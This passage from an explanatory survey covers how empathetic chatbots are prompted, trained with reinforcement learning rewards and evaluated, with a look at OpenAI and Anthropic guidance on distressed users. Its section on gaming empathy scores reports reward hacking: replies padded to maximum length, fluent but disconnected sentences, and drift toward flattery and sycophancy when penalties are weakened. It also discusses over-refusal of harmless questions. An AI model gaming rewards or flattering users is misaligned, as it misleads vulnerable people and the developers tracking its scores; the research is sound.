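Developers can get much of the empathetic tone from a system prompt, without any training. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses system prompts at four levels of empathy. The lowest forbids emotional language. The third includes the instruction "Acknowledge their feelings and validate their experience", and the highest makes warmth the top priority in every interaction.

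How well a prompt works depends on the model. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two small models the same simple request for an empathetic reply, and an AI judge preferred GPT-4o's more than 96% of the time. After fine-tuning and DPO, the best small models beat GPT-4o. Training can therefore help small models most, such as those that run on a phone, though no human judged these replies.

A prompt can also avoid some side effects of training. In the motivational interviewing study, Chen and colleagues found that instructions alone made the models more respectful of the client's position without making them less focused on the goal. The loss of focus therefore came from the preference training rather than from being attentive to the client.

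But more detailed instructions don't supply the missing judgement. Gong and colleagues rewrote their prompts to ask for a realistic pace of recovery, a wider mix of strategies and closer responses to each message. The simulated clients began to recover later, as real ones do. The mix of strategies barely changed, and the top two still made up 79% of the counsellor's messages. The replies remained only loosely connected to the client's emotions. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also did not become much more responsive.

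## How does reinforcement learning reward empathy?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply it trains on. A short program can score a mathematics reply by checking the answer, but there is no correct answer to check a comforting reply against. Asking distressed people to rate thousands of practice replies would be slow and ethically risky, so researchers mostly use language models to score them. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score well, whether or not they would comfort a person.

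### A simulated user with a mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a chatbot talk to a simulated user and used that user's final mood as the reward. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took the simulated user from SAGE, a system that some of them had helped build for testing chatbots. It is a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, that follows a character description with four parts:

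- The persona gives a name, age, job, hobbies, habits and way of speaking. A model invents these from three lines of everyday chat and a personality trait.
- The background tells what happened, who is in conflict and what the person has already tried. It also describes which kinds of reply should raise or lower the person's mood.
- The goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk.
- The hidden intention is what the person really wants from the talk. The simulated user may hint at it but must not reveal it.

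There are eight hidden intentions, spread almost evenly over the 500 training scenarios.

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in reflecting on what happened and growing from it | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| Someone to listen while they pour out their feelings | 63 |
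| An explanation of other people's behaviour | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 |

After each chatbot reply, the simulator answers a fixed list of questions, including what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what this character would think and feel on reading it. The simulator then gives a number between −10 and +10, which is added to a mood score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt has the simulator write the user's next message to match the new mood. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user breaks off the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation ends after at most ten turns.

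The reward for the whole conversation is simple:

reward = final mood score ÷ 100

A conversation that leaves the simulated user at 80 therefore earns 0.8. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", partly because the simulator writes out its reasons for every change in mood. That word is too strong, because a person can read the reasons and disagree with them but can't check the score against a fact, as they could with the answer to an equation.

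The chatbot is also told that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. These instructions come in two versions, neither of which mentions honesty. In the "think-then-say" version, the model must write down its thoughts about the friend's feelings and how to respond before it writes the reply. A pair of tags separates the thoughts from the reply, and an output without the tags gets a reward of zero. The reward otherwise depends on the effect of the replies, not on the thoughts themselves.

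### Turning four rewards into a training signal

A reward of 0.5 could be a good result with a difficult simulated user or a poor one with an easy user. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) accounts for this by having the model attempt the same scenario several times and comparing the attempts. RLVER's GRPO runs use four conversations per scenario.

Suppose that the four conversations earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage":

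advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.045. The standard deviation is the square root of that mean, about 0.212.

| Conversation | Reward | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.41 |

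Training then makes the chatbot's words in conversation D more likely and its words in A less likely. B and C have no direct effect.

Because only the differences within the group count, rewards of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08 would give the same advantages, even though all four conversations went badly. If all four rewards were 0.5, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scenario. The method also doesn't identify which sentence made D succeed. If D contained a perceptive question and a flattering falsehood, both would become more likely.

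GRPO limits how far one update can move the model. For each output it maximises

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where ρ is how likely the updated model is to produce the output, divided by how likely the model was to produce it before the update. With ε at 0.2, suppose an update makes conversation D 1.5 times as likely. The formula counts the ratio as only 1.2, so the model gains nothing by going beyond that. The versions of GRPO in Kardia-R1 and Empathy-R1, two projects from the previous section, also penalise the model for drifting too far from where reinforcement learning began.

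RLVER's best result came from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has the same kind of limit. PPO needs only one conversation per scenario because a second network predicts the reward, and training compares the actual reward with that prediction.

### What RLVER's training changed

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 100 new scenarios from the Sentient Benchmark, which also uses SAGE. The table shows the simulated users' average final mood on the benchmark and in everyday chat, and the model's scores on a mathematics test and a coding test.

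| Training | Written reasoning | Sentient Benchmark | Everyday chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

The untrained model left the simulated user with a score below 10 in 76% of conversations. After PPO with written reasoning, that share fell to 9%, and the share reaching the maximum score rose from 2% to 42%. The trained model's average of 79.2 was close to that of much larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4), but it had been trained on 500 scenarios of the same kind as the test.

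Everyday chat is a better test of how far the skill carries over, and training helped there too, but much less than in the kind of conversation it targeted. The simulated users wanted things like a chat about a shared interest. The best trained model still failed in nearly a third of its conversations and scored 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o and 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Mathematics scores fell slightly in every version and coding scores rose slightly. The best model's score for following precise instructions also fell slightly, from 70.4 to 68.6. But none of the three tests measures factual recall, which empathy-centred reinforcement learning weakened in research from October 2026.

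The style of the replies changed much more. The untrained model tended to offer solutions, and early in training nearly everything it tried lowered the simulated user's mood, including its attempts at empathy. As training went on, it praised the user more and far more often used "deep empathy", which includes restating the problem with sympathy and responding to a need the user has only implied. Advice stayed rare, but in the best version it began to improve the user's mood, which suggests the model had learned something about when to give advice.

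Written reasoning seems to have helped the model avoid formulaic replies. Models trained without it tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you". But when a language model graded the PPO versions on separate skills, the version without written reasoning stood out for practical suggestions, while the version with it was better at identifying what the user needed.

The researchers also tried a stricter, more reserved simulated user, whose mood rose after 33% of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52% for the easier user. Trained with the stricter user, the PPO model with written reasoning reached only 66.4 on the benchmark, and the one without it reached 19.8, barely above the untrained model. Even when tested on the stricter user, the models trained on the easier one did better. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely pleases a reserved user and so gets little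 useful feedback. In GRPO, a group of equally unsuccessful conversations gives the model nothing to learn from. These runs used PPO, but it has a similar problem when rewards hardly vary.

### Other ways to score a reply

RLVER bases its reward only on how the recipient feels at the end. Other methods use different criteria. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply from several points of view. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to estimate what the particular user would prefer. Yuan and colleagues use a written rubric for Kardia-R1, and Yao and colleagues train Empathy-R1 with a reward model that learned from counsellors' answers.

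| Method | Signal | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERM | A model scores the reply as supporter, recipient and bystander | The same model before training | 66.6 against 60.1 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence |
| Kardia-R1 | A rubric with five criteria, plus checks on format and on the emotion named | The same model after fine-tuning only | Consistency of voice 4.64 against 4.39; empathy almost unchanged |
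| Empathy-R1 | A reward model separates suitable from unsuitable answers | Five other models, ranked by members of the public | First place 44.3% of the time, and 37.5% on a second set of questions |
| Echo-N1 | A judge infers the user's preferences and compares the reply with a reference | The base model, in simulated conversations | 14 successes in 30, against none |

The results are not comparable with one another, because each project used its own test.

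PERM follows a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981. He described empathy as a cycle in which a supporter understands someone's experience, expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. The chatbot first writes a private analysis of the user's state and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for understanding and the reply for how well it expresses concern. It also estimates how the recipient would receive the reply. PERM combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest. With invented scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average would be 0.75, but the harmonic mean is

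3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/0.25) = 0.5

A chatbot therefore can't make up for misunderstanding someone by sounding very warm. A fourth score, from the bystander's point of view, covers whether the reply is clear, concise, accurate and free of excessive flattery. It can only reduce the reward:

reward = empathy score + 0.5 × (bystander score − 1)

If the bystander score in the example is 0.6, the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.3. PERM also deducts points for very long replies.

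Wang, Zheng and colleagues had 68 people compare replies and found that the preference for PERM depended on the situation and the model it was compared with. On situations from EmpatheticDialogues, participants preferred PERM to the untrained model for empathy 62.5% of the time. They were evenly split between PERM and a model trained with a general-purpose reward model, but preferred PERM 66.7% of the time on the harder EQ-Bench3 situations. The choice of base model matters more than the reward. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, scored 83.1 on EQ-Bench3 before PERM training, far above the PERM-trained Qwen2.5-7B, and PERM raised its score only to 85.7.

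Kardia-R1 gives equal weight to whether the output has the required parts, whether it names the user's emotion correctly, and how it scores on a rubric covering relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency of voice and safety. A developer can read the rubric to see what the model is learning to do, which is harder with a reward model that returns a single unexplained number. Most of Kardia-R1's gain in empathy came from fine-tuning, as the previous section described, but the choice of reward also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the rubric with a reward model trained on preferences, reinforcement learning undid some of what the model had learned from examples. Its empathy score fell from 3.74 after fine-tuning to 3.10, and its accuracy in naming emotions fell from 66% to 45%.

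The reward model for Empathy-R1 converts a question and an answer into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Its training is contrastive, meaning that it learns from pairs. For each question, one answer comes from a professional counsellor, and the other expresses the wrong emotion, consists of stock phrases or belongs to a different question. Training reduces this loss:

loss = max( 0, similarity to bad answer − similarity to good answer + margin )

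If the margin is 0.2, the good answer's similarity is 0.7 and the bad answer's is 0.6, the loss is 0.1, so training pushes the two further apart. If the bad answer's similarity drops to 0.4, the loss is zero. During reinforcement learning, a new answer gets 1 point if its similarity to the question passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, plus another point if it follows the required reasoning format.

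This reward directly discourages generic comfort, because the bad examples include stock phrases. But similarity to the question is a crude measure of a good answer, because sensible and foolish advice about the same divorce could both pass the threshold. The readers' preference for Empathy-R1 is therefore stronger evidence of good answers than the reward is. Readers also preferred it on questions from an older collection, where they ranked the runner-up first 28.0% of the time.

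Echo-N1 is a companion model from the company NatureSelect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues observe that the same warm reply can seem natural to an expressive user and intrusive to a reserved one. People also don't always know what they want. Someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical help in a stressful week. During training, a judge therefore reads the conversation so far, infers what the user would welcome at that moment, and decides whether the chatbot's reply suits them better than a middling reply written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A second judge rewards replies that sound human.

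The personalised judge was right 93.3% of the time on conversations like those in its training data, but only 69.0% of the time when another model had written the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92.0% of the time on the unfamiliar set, although it needed a very long prompt. Personalised judgement is a sensible aim, but this judge might misread many users whose conversations differ from its training data. Echo-N1 also scored lower than its base model, 34.6 against 45.5, on the company's own test of memory, common sense and consistency. Fine-tuning lowered the score, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss.

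### When the simulator is also the examiner

By default, RLVER uses the same model, DeepSeek-V3, to play the user in training and in testing, so any bias in how it scores replies affects both, even though the scenarios differ. If it scores a certain kind of sympathetic phrase too highly, the chatbot can learn to use such phrases, and the benchmark will count them as empathy.

In an outside check, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran RLVER's released model on EQ-Bench3. It scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 for Qwen2.5-7B without RLVER training. The untrained model reached 61.6 when they ran it eight times and kept the best score. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark therefore doesn't represent a sixfold improvement in general emotional skill.

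RLVER may still have taught the model something useful. EQ-Bench3 covers different situations, such as a parent deciding how to handle a teenager who picks fights to avoid doing the dishes, and a model could become better at comforting people without becoming much better at handling those. The check also comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and a language model scores EQ-Bench3. A fair test would have real people in ordinary distress talk to the model before and after training. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAGE's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That supports using the simulator to compare chatbots that haven't trained on it, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot trained to score well on it.

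Zhang, Sun and colleagues make a related criticism of SAGE, which uses one model both to play the user and to score the chatbot. A simulated user that writes cooperative messages may also give generous scores. In their own test, one model plays the user without access to the scoring criteria, another steers the story, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does the scoring. This design is more careful, but Gemini also helped produce the examples that trained Echo-N1's judge, so some of the same preferences could have shaped both the training and the test.

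### How a model can game an empathy score

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. In the clearest case here, Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained WorldPM, a large reward model that gives each reply a single number, on the same preferences as their own judge. It was right on 98% of held-out examples, more often than their judge. But when they used it for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The better replies in the training data had usually been longer, and WorldPM had learned to favour length whatever the content.

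A reward model that judges a fixed set of replies accurately may therefore still train a chatbot badly. The replies in a fixed set weren't written to score highly, whereas reinforcement learning keeps searching for high-scoring replies and will find ones that the judge overrates. With WorldPM as the judge, comparing each reply with a reference answer delayed the runaway growth in reply length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it, but neither change prevented it. The paper's own judge, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, didn't produce this growth.

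An early model for judging whether replies sounded human had a different flaw. It was given each reply without the conversation, so the chatbot learned to write sentences that sounded natural but didn't follow from what the user had said. Adding the conversation to the model's input helped.

Flattery is a more serious shortcut for a chatbot that talks to people in distress. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues weakened or removed PERM's bystander penalty, the chatbot drifted towards "ingratiating or fawning responses" that didn't solve the problem. Removing the penalty raised the warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, which would look like progress to a developer who tracked only warmth, but the overall emotional intelligence score fell from 66.6 to 64.9. Making the penalty too strong led to cautious replies and slower gains in empathy. The differences are modest and come from one series of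 runs, but they show that rewarding empathy can produce flattery when nothing in the reward discourages it.

RLVER has no such penalty. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their model did not hack the reward, because its scores improved before its replies became longer. That makes padding an unlikely explanation for the higher scores, but it doesn't rule out flattery. In 123 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user wants either praise or agreement that they did nothing wrong, and the model praised users much more often as training progressed.

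The person who lost their job after eleven years might have the hidden intention of hearing that they were not at fault. "Your manager obviously had it in for you" fits that intention perfectly, while "I don't know why they let you go" is more honest but fits it less well. If the first reply leads to a final mood of 80 and the second to 50, GRPO will push the model towards the first, and nothing in the reward accounts for the manager's side of the story.

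In 132 of the other scenarios, the user wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection, and empty reassurance should lower the user's mood. The model isn't told the user's intention in advance, so it has to infer it from hints and can't succeed by flattering everyone. It may instead learn to flatter the people who want flattery. This could be harmless when someone seeks comfort after a loss, but it is sycophancy when someone has treated a partner badly and wants to hear otherwise. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the trained model endorsed a false or one-sided account, so the size of this risk in RLVER is unknown.

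### Do automated judges agree with experts?

All of these methods except Empathy-R1 use a language model to judge what counts as empathetic. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgments on 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a human offered support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions from four rating schemes, including EPITOME.

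The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Across the 21 questions, the median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.58 on 15 questions. Crowd workers were less reliable.

The model probably isn't a better judge than an expert, despite its slightly higher number. The 0.58 comes from comparing individual experts with each other, while the 0.60 comes from comparing the model with the median of all three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. The result is still good for the models, which also tended to struggle on the same questions as the experts.

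Agreement depended heavily on what the question asked.

| Question about the supporter's message | Median agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 |
| Does it use paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 |

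The experts often disagreed about whether a message conveys real understanding, which is harder to judge than whether it contains a question mark or a suggestion. EPITOME calls this category "interpretation," so the good agreement among its own trained annotators evidently doesn't carry over to every group of raters. This is a problem for reward design because understanding is the main target of RLVER and PERM's rewards. A model that matches the experts on understanding can still be an unreliable standard, because the experts don't agree among themselves.

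A reward that splits empathy into many scores may contain less independent information than it appears to. One scheme for scoring empathy asks separately whether a message would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted, cared for and so on. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' answers to eight of its nine questions overlapped heavily, as if most of them reflected a single overall impression.

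Agreement also varies with the quality being judged. Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to tell human-written replies from machine-written ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only 42% to 51% of the time. A model that recognises empathetic moves about as well as an expert can still fail at a related judgement.

For training, the most important limitation is that people wrote all the supportive messages Kumar and colleagues studied, so the study doesn't show whether an automated judge remains reliable once a model has learned, over thousands of attempts, to raise its score. WorldPM was also accurate until a chatbot was trained to raise its scores. To test this, researchers would need experts to rate replies from successive stages of training, then check whether the experts' scores keep rising along with the judge's.

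## How do OpenAI and Anthropic shape replies to distressed users?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a description of how their chatbots should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Each company trains its models to follow its description, then tests how closely their replies match it. Emotional support takes up only a small part of each document.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

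OpenAI wants its models to sound sympathetic unless someone prefers otherwise. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a major revision in February 2025, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the levels for tone and truthfulness, and the company's *Model Release Notes* give the level of a section on relationships that it added in October 2025.

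| Instruction | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a suitable tone, including warmth | Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication |
| Be truthful and objective | User | Users and developers, but only explicitly |
| Support the user's ties to other people | Root | Nobody, whatever the conversation or system prompt contains |

Someone who writes in short, businesslike sentences may therefore get a cooler reply without asking for one. But being upset is not an explicit instruction to distort the facts, so under the written guidelines a user's distress should change an answer's tone but not its truthfulness.

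The Spec's section on relationships, "Respect real-world ties", applies even when a user sees the chatbot as a companion. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. In the same update, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to delusions and mania. Models should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

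OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, the model should encourage these users to involve parents or other trusted adults. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update from October 2026, with clearer guidance on subjects including memory and personalization.

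The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they behave now. OpenAI tries to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, and acknowledges that training can lag behind it or accidentally teach something that contradicts it.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, whereas Askell and Carlsmith write *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude. They also try to explain each rule, because they think training Claude on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of itself.

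Anthropic suggests that if it trained Claude to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when a referral wouldn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the user's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, without an experiment to support it. The idea is plausible, since researchers have found that later training can shift a model's character in unexpected ways.

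In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants, without being paternalistic or dishonest. If a user asks for help with code and says their boss will fire them unless they fix it, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Askell and Carlsmith leave that choice to Claude, so just fixing the code could be the more considerate reply.

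Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. But Claude has to guess what the person would endorse, often from a single conversation, and a lonely user might sincerely endorse a habit that is making them lonelier. OpenAI's guidance instead focuses on signs that attachment to the chatbot is coming at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. These signs are easier to define, but a chatbot can still judge them only from what the user tells it.

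Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should "basically never" lie or actively deceive anyone, although it may keep an opinion to itself. This rules out even the white lies that many people tell, such as saying they love a gift they dislike. Honesty is one of the constitution's ethical principles, which generally take priority over helpfulness, so Claude shouldn't comfort someone with a falsehood. It should still be tactful and caring.

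Suppose the person who lost their job after eleven years has mentioned three written warnings for lateness and asks, "Could I have prevented this?" An honest and kind reply could say that the warnings probably mattered, that such a pattern is easier to see afterwards, and that one dismissal doesn't cancel eleven years of work. "No, there was nothing you could have done" would probably be a white lie, and "Yes" might be accurate but would be needlessly harsh on its own. Choosing which true things to say can make a reply kinder, but it can also mislead. If the reply answered the question without mentioning the warnings, the user could come away with a false belief even though every sentence was true.

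### From written guidance to training

OpenAI has trained its models to respond to self-harm with supportive, empathic language since early 2023, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In October 2025 the company described a broader effort covering psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI follows five steps for each:

1. Map the different kinds of potential harm.
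2. Measure them with tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model further and change the product to reduce unsafe outcomes.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

OpenAI's staff write detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. OpenAI uses these guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. This is efficient, but if a guide contains a mistake, the model can learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it.

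OpenAI has a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with its work on replies to distressed users by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models or giving general advice. OpenAI does not explain exactly how it used their work in training. The ideal replies would suit supervised fine-tuning and the ratings could train a reward model, but the company says only that it "post-trains" the model.

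In a December 2025 post, Anthropic described two ways it shapes Claude's replies to people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward appropriate replies. It decides what is appropriate using people's feedback on how Claude should act and data it generates about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

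Those two kinds of data can favour different replies, since people sometimes prefer agreement to candour, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it balances them.

On Claude.ai, a small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and can trigger a banner, separate from the reply, that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. At OpenAI, software can pass a message that shows acute distress to a different model from the one the user selected, so the tone of the reply may change.

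### OpenAI's sample replies

The table breaks down OpenAI's sample reply to the user who fears that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, which comes after a long conversation.

| Words in the reply | What they do |
|---|---|
| "you're clearly scared and under a lot of stress right now" | Name the feeling and accept it |
| "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" | Reject the belief |
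| "it doesn't mean it's actually happening" | Separate feeling targeted from being targeted |
| "may still feel unusual or unexplained" | Acknowledge the strangeness of what the user saw without explaining it |
| "That doesn't mean you're 'crazy'" | Reassure the user without agreeing |

The reply first names the user's fear. It then rejects only the claim about thoughts and leaves open whether something flew over the house, which the user may really have seen. Next, it offers a grounding exercise, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and gives the US crisis number. It ends with a question about what feels most frightening.

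The reply also has weaknesses. It says the feeling means the user is stressed and "paying very close attention", which is a guess, since the user may be having a psychotic episode. It suggests a doctor only "if these thoughts keep scaring you", which seems too mild for someone who already believes that outsiders are controlling their mind. It is also a lot for a panicking person to read, at more than 300 words under several headings. OpenAI presents the reply as an example of what it teaches its models, not as evidence of how a person in that state would react.

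In a second sample, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what the user gets from people, "not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That fits the Spec's section on real-world ties, and the user's answer could show whether they fear being judged or have nobody to call. But the model also claims a feeling when it says it is "really glad" the user enjoys talking with it. It adds that it can be there "anytime", and constant availability may be one reason the user prefers AIs to people.

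### OpenAI's October 2025 results

OpenAI compared an updated version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, with earlier models. An automated grader checked whether replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area complied with the company's guides. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

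| Area | Compliant before (August GPT-5) | Compliant after | Fall in automated failures | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 27% doesn't show how often ChatGPT had been handling such conversations properly in ordinary use. For real traffic, the company estimates that non-compliant replies fell by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

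In every area, the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated grader did. Other things being equal, they should have found a larger one, because they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two tests may have used different conversations, or the clinicians may have noticed faults that the guides don't cover. Either way, the clinicians' figures are probably the better measure of how much the replies improved.

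Clinicians also disagreed among themselves about whether a reply was desirable. They gave the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If clinicians called half the replies undesirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. An observed agreement of 74% would then equal a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A model can therefore follow OpenAI's guide 97% of the time and still give replies that many clinicians would have written differently.

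OpenAI warned in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. For example, a model might mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. In October, the company reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The accompanying chart covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Continuing to withhold those instructions is essential, but it is only part of supporting someone well.

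These results are for GPT-4o and the original GPT-5, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI has replaced the default model several times since.

### Anthropic's December 2025 tests

Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models in three situations involving suicide or self-harm. It left out the system prompt to see the effect of training alone. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

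| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| A longer conversation | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Recovery from a conversation that has gone wrong | 91% | 73% | 36% |

The single messages were artificial. Some were written as if by users in crisis who wanted details of self-harm methods, and others were harmless questions about subjects such as suicide prevention research. The models refused 0.075% or less of the harmless questions. These questions matter because a model that refused to discuss suicide with anyone could still score perfectly on the dangerous messages.

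In the longer conversations, Anthropic tested more aspects of a supportive reply, including whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much. Progress is clearer in these conversations because even the older model handled single messages almost perfectly. Anthropic attributes some of this progress to newer models being better at "empathetically acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them".

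For the recovery test, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. A newer model had to take over partway through. Changing course is hard because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, but Opus 4.5 did better here than in the longer conversations. The two tests used different conversations, so the percentages are better for comparing models within a test than for ranking the tests by difficulty. In a related test of sycophancy, Anthropic's models recovered far less often, and the company suspects a trade-off with warmth.

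### What outside tests find

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, responded differently depending on which risk factor a user mentioned. The paper warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when it detects a risk may discourage the user from seeking help or leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned.

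Chatbots have more trouble when users don't say directly that they are in danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, including 300 role plays about suicide designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All the chatbots did worse with eating disorders, where the signs can look like dieting, discipline or fitness. A warm reply could do harm here, because a chatbot that misses the signs may congratulate the user on their willpower.

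*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October, covered new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, measured this pattern in 25 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for the researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria. A language model drafted the criteria for most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of these criteria and added 1,731 more. They also weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation.

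score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

This example uses the real scoring method with invented weights. Suppose a checklist gives 20 points for recognising the risk, 15 for giving a crisis line, 10 for showing compassion and 5 for helping the person calm down. A reply that only recognises the risk and shows compassion would score 30 out of 50, or 60%.

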